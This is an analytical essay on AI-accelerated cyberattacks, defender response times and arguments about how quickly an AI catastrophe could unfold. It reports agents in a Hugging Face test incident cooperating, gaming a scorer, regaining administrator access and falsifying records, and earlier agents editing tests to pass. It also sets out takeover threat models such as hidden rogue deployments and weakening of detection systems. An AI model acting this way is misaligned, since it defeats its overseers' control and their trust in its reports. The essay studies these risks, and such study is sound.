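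Published cases rarely separate the time spent investigating from the time spent deciding what to do, and DIVD's 19 hours probably include both. Agents can speed up investigation, as they did when Hugging Face analysed its logs in hours instead of days, but they can't settle who has the authority to take a payment system offline. In TechRadar's *The new cyber gap is response latency*, a risk consultant argues that responses now stall at this decision because many organisations haven't agreed in advance which systems to isolate first. Neely (2026), in *Hours, not weeks (McKinsey & Company)*, describes a case where a critical flaw stayed open for 11 days because no team could override a freeze on software changes. He relies on a summary of McKinsey's article, so the case is only an illustration.

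People who run the agents themselves can contain them fastest. AISI's staff ended all their test runs within an hour of noticing the problem. A victim has to find every account and server the intruder has touched, which may explain why DIVD needed nine hours.

Verizon, the US telecom company, found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw that attackers were already exploiting, up from 32 a year earlier. They fully patched only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data end in October 2025, before the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks, so agents don't explain the slowdown.

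Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a median of only 9 days to fix a flaw, using data that his company, Qualys, supplied to Verizon. The figures probably differ because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while Verizon waits until an organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere. Abbasi blames slow fixes on the growing workload. Qualys recorded 527 million cases of exploited flaws in 2025, nearly eight times as many as four years earlier, and 35% of them were still unfixed after 28 days. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, according to iXBT.

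### The 1-10-60 rule

An older rule of thumb gives defenders one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remove the intruder. Even working one stage at a time, a team that followed the rule could finish in 71 minutes, well within the 2018 average breakout time of almost two hours.

The average breakout time then fell from 84 minutes in 2022 to 29 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*. The same team would now finish about 40 minutes after the average intruder had spread, and the fastest intruder would have left the first computer before the detection minute was over. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said in a speech quoted in IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO* that "When attacker has inference speed, there is no breakout time." That is an exaggeration, since agents in documented attacks often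 needed minutes or hours between steps, but the rule now leaves little margin.

The rule also measures how busy the defenders are rather than how much harm they prevent. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical team that answers every alert within its five-minute target, but in the attack Microsoft described, the agent was already extracting data after five minutes. Meeting the old rule would still be a big improvement for most organisations. DIVD took 19 minutes to notice its attack, which is quick by ordinary standards but well over the one-minute target.

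### A worked example of containment

Security consultant David Kennedy told CNN that in an attack on one of his customers, more than 30 types of agents stole data and encrypted the company's files within 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, according to IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*. Nobody has independently verified his account, but its timings provide example values for the formula for harm before containment.

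Suppose 30 agents each issue 1,500 commands an hour, one command in a thousand does damage, and each damaging command costs the victim £1,000. The figure of 1,500 commands an hour is a high estimate for one agent, since ARTEX probably needed several agents to reach that rate.

| Time until stopped | Commands | Expected damaging commands | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 10,500 | 10.5 | £10,500 |
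| 1 hour | 45,000 | 45 | £45,000 |
| 4.5 hours | 202,500 | 202.5 | £202,500 |

If the agents keep finding new things to damage, a company saves £157,500 by responding in one hour instead of four and a half. But if they finish after 14 minutes, as Kennedy's attackers did, the loss is £10,500 with either response time.

Defenders can't choose how many agents attack, but they can shorten the time to containment. The first reductions are easy because much of that time is spent waiting. If DIVD's 19 hours included time spent deciding who could disconnect a server, a written agreement reached in one meeting beforehand might have saved several hours. Getting from one hour to ten minutes costs much more. Keeping one extra person on watch around the clock requires at least five employees, and whoever is on duty would still have to understand the alert and act within minutes.

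Once a team can respond within about an hour, slowing the agents down is usually cheaper than responding even faster. Suppose the company caps each account at 100 commands an hour and the agents have stolen 30 accounts. The agents can then issue 3,000 commands an hour, so the 10,500 commands take three and a half hours instead of 14 minutes. A team that responds in one hour prevents 71% of the harm. A team that takes four and a half hours still prevents none of it, so the cap helps only if the team also responds reasonably quickly.

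### Limits that need no human reaction

A cap of this kind is called a rate limit. It works against attacks that require many requests, such as guessing passwords or copying a customer database record by record. For similar reasons, Deepwatch, a security company, recommends defences aimed at agents' speed and use of resources. False alarms are fairly harmless because a legitimate user only has to wait. The main drawback is that large legitimate jobs, such as the monthly payroll, need an exemption, which an attacker could exploit. A rate limit also can't stop a single command that deletes an archive, and attackers can get around it by spreading their requests over more accounts.

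Banks can delay large or unusual transfers, which gives the customer or the bank time to cancel a payment that would be impossible to recover once sent. In the UK, a bank that has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours. Delays are especially useful when a single payment accounts for most of the loss. But someone whose payment is wrongly delayed can lose the house they were about to buy. Thieves can also split the money into payments too small to trigger a delay. If nobody checks a payment while it is held, the delay only postpones the theft.

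Stock markets use circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall too far. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally pauses trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall pauses it again, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. A pause stops trading programs from reacting to one another, as a five-second pause did in the Flash Crash, but it also prevents honest investors from selling. In March 2020, the US circuit breakers stopped trading four times because of fears about the pandemic, not a malfunctioning program.

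A stock market circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices fall too far, can make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before the halt. China introduced one in January 2016, and it ended trading early on two of the first four days. The authorities suspended it that week, though economists disagree about how much of the selling it had caused. A company could use the same idea for its own agents, for example by stopping all refunds when the hourly total reaches three times the usual amount, but this would not catch an agent that stole slowly enough to stay below the threshold.

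Software can also revoke an account's credentials as soon as the account's behaviour looks suspicious. This can stop an agent within seconds, wherever it is running, provided every service checks whether the credentials are still valid. Revoking access is easier when each agent has its own identity, because revoking a key that several systems share stops them all. In a VentureBeat survey of 89 organisations that use or test agents, those that gave each agent a separate identity were almost twice as likely to say they could revoke an agent's access within minutes, according to iXBT.

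False alarms are a serious problem here because attacks are rare. Suppose a company has 20,000 accounts and the software wrongly locks one in 10,000 of them each day, or 60 a month. If thieves take over one account that month and the software catches them, 60 of the 61 lockouts affect innocent users. After a few months, the company may switch the software off. Attackers can also trigger lockouts on purpose to keep the defenders out, or create spare credentials beforehand, as the ConnectWise attackers did.

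Services don't have to guess who is suspicious if they refuse every request outside an account's agreed task. Eurasia Review gives the example of a supplier that may read thousands of one customer's engineering drawings, but no one else's. The file service can refuse a request for another customer's drawing without knowing whether it came from a thief, an agent or an honest mistake. This makes damaging commands rarer at any speed. But someone first has to define every task precisely, and a definition that is too narrow will block legitimate work. The thief can still take any drawing the supplier is allowed to read.

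A model provider can close a customer's account, which at once stops every agent that depends on it. This works equally well against misaligned agents and malicious operators, as long as they can't switch to another model. Providers often don't make the cut-off automatic. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it identified them, but took ten days to work out the full extent of the campaign. The provider also can't cut off an agent that runs an open model on stolen hardware. A mistaken ban could leave a company without the agents that serve its customers or protect its systems. Hugging Face had a milder version of this problem when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs.

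### Project Glasswing

Some people expect fast agents to help defenders as much as attackers, since both can use them to look for flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, offers evidence on this. The company gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteer maintainers.

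Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security experts had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

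The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the May counts for flaws of all severities, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives those for the project's fifth month.

| | 22 May 2026 | Fifth month |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
| Patched | 97 | 202 or 421 |

Anthropic's public ledger lists 202 flaws as fixed, but its dashboard lists 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Even the higher figure is under 2% of the flagged total. That percentage makes repair look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws in May. By the fifth month they had patched 8% if the ledger is right, or roughly 17% if the dashboard is. Anthropic noted in May that maintainers normally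 have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By the fifth month, that period had ended or nearly ended for every flaw Anthropic had reported by 22 May.

Checking was also a bottleneck, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report. Garrity found that Claude rated the severity of 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings, one of which was a real vulnerability. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to judge its claims. The project is therefore good evidence that agents can find flaws faster than people can process them, but the number of serious flaws is less certain.

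Attackers have less work to do than the people who patch software. They need only one flaw that gets them into one target, and they don't have to write a fix or avoid breaking anyone's software. Sam Rubin of Unit 42, the incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, described an intrusion in which a system of agents used 50 weaknesses and attack paths within ten hours, according to IT Brew. He estimated that people would have needed a couple of weeks. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

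A finished patch can also help attackers, because an agent can use it to find the flaw within hours, as in the case Google found. Everyone who hasn't installed the patch is then exposed. If defenders find flaws faster but users don't install patches any faster, the defenders may briefly make those users less safe.

### The defenders' reply

Volunteer projects may be the hardest case, because companies that fix their own code don't have to wait for an outside maintainer. Anthropic reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of its Claude Security tool, far more than the open-source maintainers had patched. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models, but they suggest that organisational delays explain much of the gap.

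Anthropic also argues that the balance will eventually favour defenders, because one fix protects everyone who installs it and developers could use such models to remove flaws before they release a program. The company concedes that the transition is dangerous, because people are finding flaws quickly but patching them slowly. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes Anthropic's plan to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches. The long-run argument is plausible, but it assumes that new code won't add flaws as fast as agents remove old ones.

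Defenders also know their own systems better than attackers do. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam told Infosecurity Magazine that defenders can use each user's past behaviour to recognise unusual activity, which an intruder can't easily do. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account. Agents may therefore help defenders detect and investigate attacks about as much as they help attackers. They help less with decisions that only a manager can make, or with patches that thousands of separate owners have to install.

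Abbasi argues that companies should automate repair as well, because three more years of tools and pressure have not made human-run patching faster. His company sells such automation. Automatic patching would shorten the 43 days considerably, but a bad patch would reach every machine sooner, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did. A company can limit that risk by installing each patch on a few machines first and waiting to see whether they crash, but a longer wait gives attackers more time to reach the other machines.

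## Arguments about how quickly a catastrophe could unfold

None of the attacks documented so far came close to a catastrophe, such as the deaths of millions of people or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Researchers disagree about how quickly one could happen. Some of their arguments are about how long the harmful actions would take to carry out, and others are about how fast AI becomes more capable. These speeds can differ, since a sudden jump in capability could still lead to a slow disaster.

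### Minds that run faster than ours

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a digital mind that can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. He reasons that because electronic hardware works far faster than brain cells, a mind running on it could also think far faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A teacup falling from a table would seem to it to take over an hour to reach the floor. If such a mind turned against people, it could plan further actions before anyone understood what it had already done.

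In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch suggested using slow-motion video of a crowd to convey the difference in speed between AI systems and people, because people slowed down about a hundredfold hardly seem to move. Transistors switch roughly 10 million times as fast as brain cells fire. If AI systems thought faster than people by the same factor, they would have the equivalent of 116 days to act in each second, and 10 million years in each year.

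The speed of transistors is a poor guide to how quickly a model can choose actions, because each choice takes an enormous number of transistor operations. GPT-6 Astra takes about 15 seconds per batch of actions on short office tasks. On long ones, it is perhaps six times as fast as a skilled person, but it makes mistakes.

Faster thinking doesn't shorten the other parts of a plan, and by Amdahl's law those parts limit the overall speedup. Suppose a plan needs a month of thinking and a month of waiting for deliveries. At 10,000 times human speed, the thinking takes about four minutes, but the plan still takes a month.

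Bostrom recognised this limit and expected a very fast mind to prefer working with digital objects. His argument is therefore strongest for harms that happen entirely inside computers, and much weaker for a fast catastrophe in the physical world, unless people have already connected the necessary machines to a network.

### Many fast copies

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI wouldn't need to be smarter than people to defeat them. He reasoned that because training a model takes far more computation than running it, a company that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same hardware to run a huge number of copies. If the copies shared a goal that conflicted with human interests, humanity would face an opponent with human skills and a comparable population.

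His numbers came from earlier estimates by Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR. She put the training of a human-level AI at roughly 10³⁰ operations and running one copy at 10¹⁴ operations per second:

**10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years of work**

That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year. Karnofsky thought they could earn money, recruit human helpers and set up protected sites for their hardware, but he didn't claim that this would take only minutes.

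The result depends heavily on how much computation training takes. If a developer reached human-level AI with a thousandth of the computation and each copy needed the same amount to run, the hardware would support about 317,000 copies for a year. One agent cost $3 an hour in the OSWorld tests, and at that rate 300 million agents would cost $900 million an hour. A developer with its own chips would pay less, but it could also switch the chips off. The argument therefore also requires that the copies could secure their hardware before people reacted.

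Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made more modest forecasts in 2023 about a model he called GPT-2030. He expected it to work about five times as fast as a person, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. He also expected its developer to have enough computing power for 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months, which at five times human speed implies about 1.8 million copies. Running them for that period would cost about $9.5 billion at $3 an hour each.

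In a companion essay, Steinhardt added human-level planning to the model and described four ways it could cause a catastrophe. In one, a model seeking information breaks into small data centres and runs thousands of copies of itself there. At human speed, 2,500 copies do about 48 years of thinking in a week. The model then disrupts power grids and communications so that people can't shut it down. For each scenario, Steinhardt estimated a 3–20% chance that something like it would be possible with such a system. The scenarios took from weeks to years.

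His forecast of speed looks good so far, given how quickly Astra handles long office tasks. His forecast of 1.8 million agents is harder to check. OpenAI ran tens of thousands in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, but we can't tell from one test how many it could run. He also expected superhuman hacking by 2030. Claude Mythos Preview has taken over practice networks, but these had no active defenders.

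A million copies may also achieve much less than a million people with different skills, because copies tend to fail at the same tasks and often have to wait for one another's results. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries however in *Import AI 471* (2026) that AI systems coordinate better than people and also move much faster. The Hugging Face attack partly supports him, since hundreds of agents joined within a day of a breakthrough. But good coordination also spread a mistake among these agents, which spent days trying to fool a scorer that OpenAI had never switched on.

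### Abilities that become dangerous suddenly

Gradual progress can suddenly change what a system can complete. AISI's practice attack on a company network has 32 steps. If an agent must get every step right and each has the same independent chance of success, a small improvement per step greatly raises the chance of completing the whole attack.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
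|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

On a task of about 35 steps that must all succeed, an agent whose success rate per step improves from 90% to 98% goes from almost always failing to succeeding about half the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so the calculation only illustrates how a small gain in reliability per step can produce a large gain on long tasks.

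Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, gives chess as a historical example. Engines improved by about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. In 2000, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90%. These figures are rough, since that reversal would take about 15 years at exactly 50 points a year, but they still show how steady improvement can turn a weak opponent into an almost unbeatable one.

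The AI version of the argument has the added premise that dangerous abilities such as hacking, persuasion and AI research depend on much the same general skill. If so, several of them could become reliable at about the same time, and a model could go from fairly harmless to dangerous within one or two releases.

The philosopher William MacAskill objects that gradual progress should give warning, because weaker models would attempt dangerous things and fail before stronger ones succeeded. AISI's results support him: Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps of the practice attack before Mythos Preview completed it. A test that recorded only complete takeovers would have shown no progress until the first success.

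Such warnings help only if someone tests the relevant ability and counts partial progress. An unfamiliar ability may go untested because nobody thought of it. If one crucial ability arrives late, that isn't necessarily safer, because the others will have had more time to improve. Even so, "suddenly" here means over months of development, not how long an attack would take afterwards.

### Slow preparation and a short final stage

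Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a misaligned system to wait until it can win. His argument has three premises:

- A capable system would know that people would shut it down if it attacked too early.
- It could behave well or hide while it acquired access, money and a means of attack.
- By the time it attacked, its preparations could have removed people's ability to respond.

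Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that people might notice only the final stage, which could be extremely short. In a 2022 essay, he imagined everyone on Earth dying at almost the same moment. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, tells a longer story in which an AI called Sable escapes and builds up its abilities before it defeats humanity.

Suppose the preparation takes 300 days and the attack takes an hour. People who discover the plan on day 200 have 100 days to stop it, but they have less than an hour if they notice nothing until the attack begins. So how fast the catastrophe is in practice depends on how well the system can hide its preparation.

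Secrecy is hard to keep for long. A system with a 1% chance of being discovered each day has a 5% chance of staying hidden for 300 days. If the daily chance of discovery is 0.1%, the chance of staying hidden that long rises to 74%. More copies also mean more chances for one of them to leave a trace.

Yudkowsky can reply that a more capable system would leave fewer traces, and that discovering its plan might not be enough to stop it. For example, OpenAI staff saw their agents' message board more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and didn't stop the tests. His argument is weaker on the means of attack. In his best-known example, the system designs molecular machines that nobody has built, and he assumes it could get them to work with few experiments. If it needed years of laboratory work, people would have many more chances to discover the plan.

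### Human control when events speed up

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) puts the general case without relying on a particular kind of attack. The "x-risk" in the title is existential risk, meaning a threat of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Katja Grace and her co-authors set out four premises:

1. Advanced AI may produce very rapid changes in AI itself, other technologies and society.
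2. People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so faster change weakens their control.
3. Events could become so fast that people hardly influence them at all.
4. A future that people don't continually help to choose will probably be bad for them.

One argument is that AI could threaten humanity through speed alone, just as a car can crash despite perfect brakes if the driver has no time to react. The argument could apply to fast actions by AI systems, rapid development of new models, a stream of new weapons or quick social change.

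Grace and her co-authors also list five counterarguments. One is that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have. Another is that the argument seems to apply to many technologies, so it may not help identify the dangerous ones. These points are stronger against fears of general technological upheaval than against fears about agents, which can already issue commands much faster than people.

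Another counterargument is that AI also helps defenders detect and respond to threats faster. It helps less with decisions that only people can make, such as shutting down an important system.

The remaining two counterarguments are harder to test. One is that civilisation may have survived so far without much deliberate steering, in which case losing that steering would matter less. The other is that nothing has ever destroyed humanity, so anyone who predicts it should need very strong evidence. The second is a good reason to give smaller catastrophes more weight, but it is less convincing as reassurance about extinction, because if humanity had already gone extinct, no one would be here to know.

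### Physical and institutional bottlenecks

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. Researchers first have to turn a method into useful products. Companies then have to adopt the products and reorganise their work around them, which took factories decades with electric motors. Safety rules and the need for real-world testing slow adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences.

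They conclude that people will have time to notice problems and adapt. Most of the risk, they argue, comes from how AI is used, so employers, regulators and users can all intervene after a developer has built a model. They also expect that a system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with great power, and that a badly misaligned one would probably fail before then.

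This argument fits hospitals and power companies better than criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce. Several groups had used ARTEX against companies and governments within months. The Hugging Face attack also fits the argument poorly, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released, and the harm came from testing, before the usual checks on adoption could apply.

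Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security would have prevented the attack and that the agents did limited damage. That seems right about this incident. Slow adoption gives real protection against harms that an agent needs a factory, a laboratory or official authority to cause, but much less against harms it can cause through systems already connected to the internet.

### Gradual loss of influence

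People may also lose control without any recognisable attack. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano assumes that AI learns most easily to improve what we can measure. For example, a city wants less crime but can measure only reported crime. An AI system that tries to reduce reported crime might make crimes harder to report. As organisations hand more decisions to such systems, the measures improve while the things people care about get worse. People then find it increasingly hard to correct course because they depend on the same systems for information and income.

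Christiano also describes AI systems that learn to seek influence because it helps them do well in training. They behave helpfully as long as that gains them influence. Their failures could come all at once during a crisis such as a war or a major cyberattack, when one breakdown sets off others, so the gradual process he describes may end quickly.

People have often noticed bad targets and changed them, and voters and customers can punish organisations that get worse. Christiano argues that such corrections depend on people understanding what has gone wrong, which becomes difficult if AI systems write the reports, choose the evidence and run the services that an investigation would interrupt. More time therefore helps only while people keep the knowledge and authority to correct problems.

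### Processes that end badly at any speed

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that reach the same outcome regardless of who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. It doesn't matter who walks in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon catches up.

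His main story is about competition between companies. Those that let AI manage their staff grow faster, so their rivals have to do the same. Eventually the companies trade mostly with one another, too quickly for governments to follow. They supply people with cheap goods for years, which makes it hard to prove any harm, but they gradually use up the land, water and air that people need.

In one of Critch's variations, companies automate engineers before managers, and in another, the banks keep up by automating themselves. The outcome is the same because the pressure to produce more hasn't changed. He concludes that shutting down or correcting one AI system may not be enough to prevent that outcome.

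A faster version by Critch takes about two years. Automated trading organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150, and the organisations later cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five more a day, so their number doubles about every nine hours and one factory becomes 60 million in ten days. The story is this quick only because Critch leaves out the usual delays in mining, transport and construction.

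In Critch's "flash war" scenario, which requires no new factories, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and promise total retaliation for any attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in another, people with orders to retaliate act on its false report. Both versions end in a war that kills everyone. Critch adds that a slower war would leave more chances for someone to make peace.

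Critics can object that an AI system that truly served its owners would warn them before competition destroyed what they needed to live. But a company that expects to go bankrupt if it slows down alone may not act on the warning. Critch's argument is therefore a reason to want agreements between competitors as well as better-behaved agents. It doesn't show that such agreements would fail, and countries have sometimes limited dangerous competition.

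### Harms by their slowest unavoidable step

A plan can't finish faster than its slowest unavoidable step, however quickly an agent completes the others. The times below are rough judgements. "Final stage" times are counted from when the attacker has finished preparing, and "from the start" times include the preparation.

| Harm | Slowest unavoidable step | Final stage | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|
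| Data theft | Finding a way in, or copying very large files | Minutes | Minutes to days |
| Network outage | Gaining control of something many systems share | Minutes | Hours to weeks |
| Theft of money | Moving the money beyond recovery | Minutes to days | Days to weeks |
| Damage to power or water supply | Learning how a particular plant works | Minutes to hours | Weeks to months |
| Biological weapons | Laboratory work, then the spread of the disease | Weeks to months | Months to years |
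| Seizure of political control | Getting soldiers, officials and the public to obey | Days to months | Probably years |

Data theft is the clearest case of harm at machine speed, because agents have already copied databases within minutes. Very large thefts take longer. Copying ten terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours.

An attacker who controls a supplier shared by many organizations could cause a network outage as quickly as CrowdStrike did by accident with its faulty update. Most outages are reversible, but one that lasted for weeks could kill people by stopping hospitals, payments and food deliveries.

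Thieves who move money in minutes can still fail if a bank recalls it, but cryptocurrency removes much of that protection. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit within minutes, but they had broken into a supplier's computer 17 days earlier.

The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid had a similar pattern. Hackers spent at least six months in the companies' networks, then cut off about 225,000 customers within roughly half an hour. Staff restored power within hours by operating equipment by hand. An attack that destroyed large transformers would be much worse, because replacing one can take a year or more. In May 2026, Mythos Preview completed AISI's practice attack on industrial equipment. Agents may therefore shorten the preparation, although every real plant is different.

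A biological attack would take weeks or longer even with excellent advice, because experiments take time and a disease has to spread from person to person. In Steinhardt's scenario, a terrorist group with several trained biologists and a very capable AI works for two years. Two biology experts he consulted thought this exact scenario was probably infeasible. They thought other routes to a pathogen that kills 1–10% of the world's population were more realistic, though they were very uncertain about this. Health authorities would probably detect an outbreak before it spread worldwide, but might be unable to contain it.

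Political control depends on people's obedience, which an AI agent can't gain by copying data from a server. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted against it within three hours, and he lifted it about three hours later. An AI system that tried to rule today would have even less support. That could change if armies and governments came to depend on AI for their orders, weapons and information.

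Someone else may already have completed the slow step. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so Critch's flash war could kill millions within an hour, but only because states have already spent decades building the weapons. Similarly, a company that gives agents control of its payments has already done most of the preparation a thief would need. More harms will be possible within the minutes shown in the table as people connect more equipment to agents and give them more authority.

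### Cotra's view of the Hugging Face attack

Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the attack, wrote at the end of August 2026 that the attack felt more than 50% of the way from the cheating by agents that was publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In those earlier cases, a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents cooperated for days, kept working after individual agents had stopped, took risks to help the group and tried to falsify their own records.

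By her estimate, agents will probably be capable within six months of setting up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without permission. Some readers thought she expected a takeover in six months, and she later explained the steps in more detail:

1. The agents establish the hidden deployment.
2. They weaken the systems that should detect it.
3. The company unknowingly keeps supplying computing power and builds better models.
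4. The better models join the group and expand it.
5. The company hands its operations and AI research to these models.
6. Governments and armies come to depend on them, which lets the group seize power.

Only the first step falls within her six months. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the previous one had, the whole sequence would have a 26% chance. If each had a 50% chance, the whole sequence would have less than a 2% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, and there may be other routes to a takeover.

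Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks talk of rogue machines distracts from OpenAI's failures. She says basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack. She also thinks the language of autonomy and intent helps the company avoid responsibility and makes its models look powerful. She is probably right that proper isolation would have stopped these agents, but that doesn't explain why so many of them joined an attack they recognised as outside their task.

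The writer Venkatesh Rao, in an essay he produced with AI assistance, separates three claims that commentators often combine. He says the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some extent organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented a final goal of their own. They were still trying to pass a test, though in ways nobody had approved.

An unnamed reader made a related objection in a comment on a Redwood Research blog article, though not in reply to Cotra. The reader wrote that the incident shows extreme pursuit of a goal during one cyber test, but not a lasting drive for power. The reader considered the steps from that behaviour to a takeover a coherent threat model, but one that this evidence doesn't establish.

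In response to this kind of doubt, Redwood Research argues that agents with short-term goals could still make a later takeover easier. They might damage security systems, leave behind ideas that influence later models, or create a foothold for more ambitious agents. This has some precedent at OpenAI, where agents active on 19 July used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access.

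Cotra's "more than 50%" is a judgement, and there is no scale for measuring it. The figure is easiest to defend for the agents' willingness to cooperate and deceive, where the change from earlier incidents was large, and much harder to defend for power over the outside world, since the agents held no weapons, controlled no government and lost their access within days. Her concern about hidden deployments deserves more weight than the percentage because companies can test for such deployments now.

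### Whether early incidents give usable warning

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026) treats the attack as a warning shot, an early failure that alerts people to a larger danger. Such a failure is useful only if people notice it, understand it and make changes before the larger danger arrives. Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2021 that rapid progress shortens the time available to make those changes. If highly capable systems follow soon after the first clear warning, researchers and governments will have little time to act on it.

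OpenAI staff missed or underestimated signs from May onward. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that after the public attack, the company slowed frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards. This is good evidence that a visible incident can change a company's behaviour. It also suggests that signs seen only inside a company are easier to ignore.

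Nobody knows how many incidents remain hidden. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI disclosed the incident because law enforcement was already investigating. If so, similar incidents without an outside victim may never have become public.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), Cotra discussed an incident in which AI agents were skilled enough to do something alarming but did not try to hide it from people. She said this might be the clearest warning people ever get. Later agents may pay more attention to human observers. They might quietly take a company's computing power or tamper with the training of its next model. Neither would have an outside victim to report it. If the agents also falsified their logs or stopped reasoning in readable language, investigators might have to rely on another AI system's account.

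A poor response can also make the next warning less clear. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 training runs in which agents cheat, and the company discards those 90 and continues. The other ten still earn rewards, so the agents may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Cotra instead recommends fixing the tasks that reward cheating and keeping the tools that detect misbehaviour separate from those that assign rewards. She also thinks researchers should keep studying the model behind the attack under secure conditions, because shutting it away wastes a chance to learn what went wrong.

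More incidents will probably follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that complex, closely connected systems tend to produce. Frequent small failures would give companies chances to improve their isolation, monitoring and emergency procedures. But they would be less reliable evidence about agents that hide, because the incidents that come to light mostly involve careless agents.
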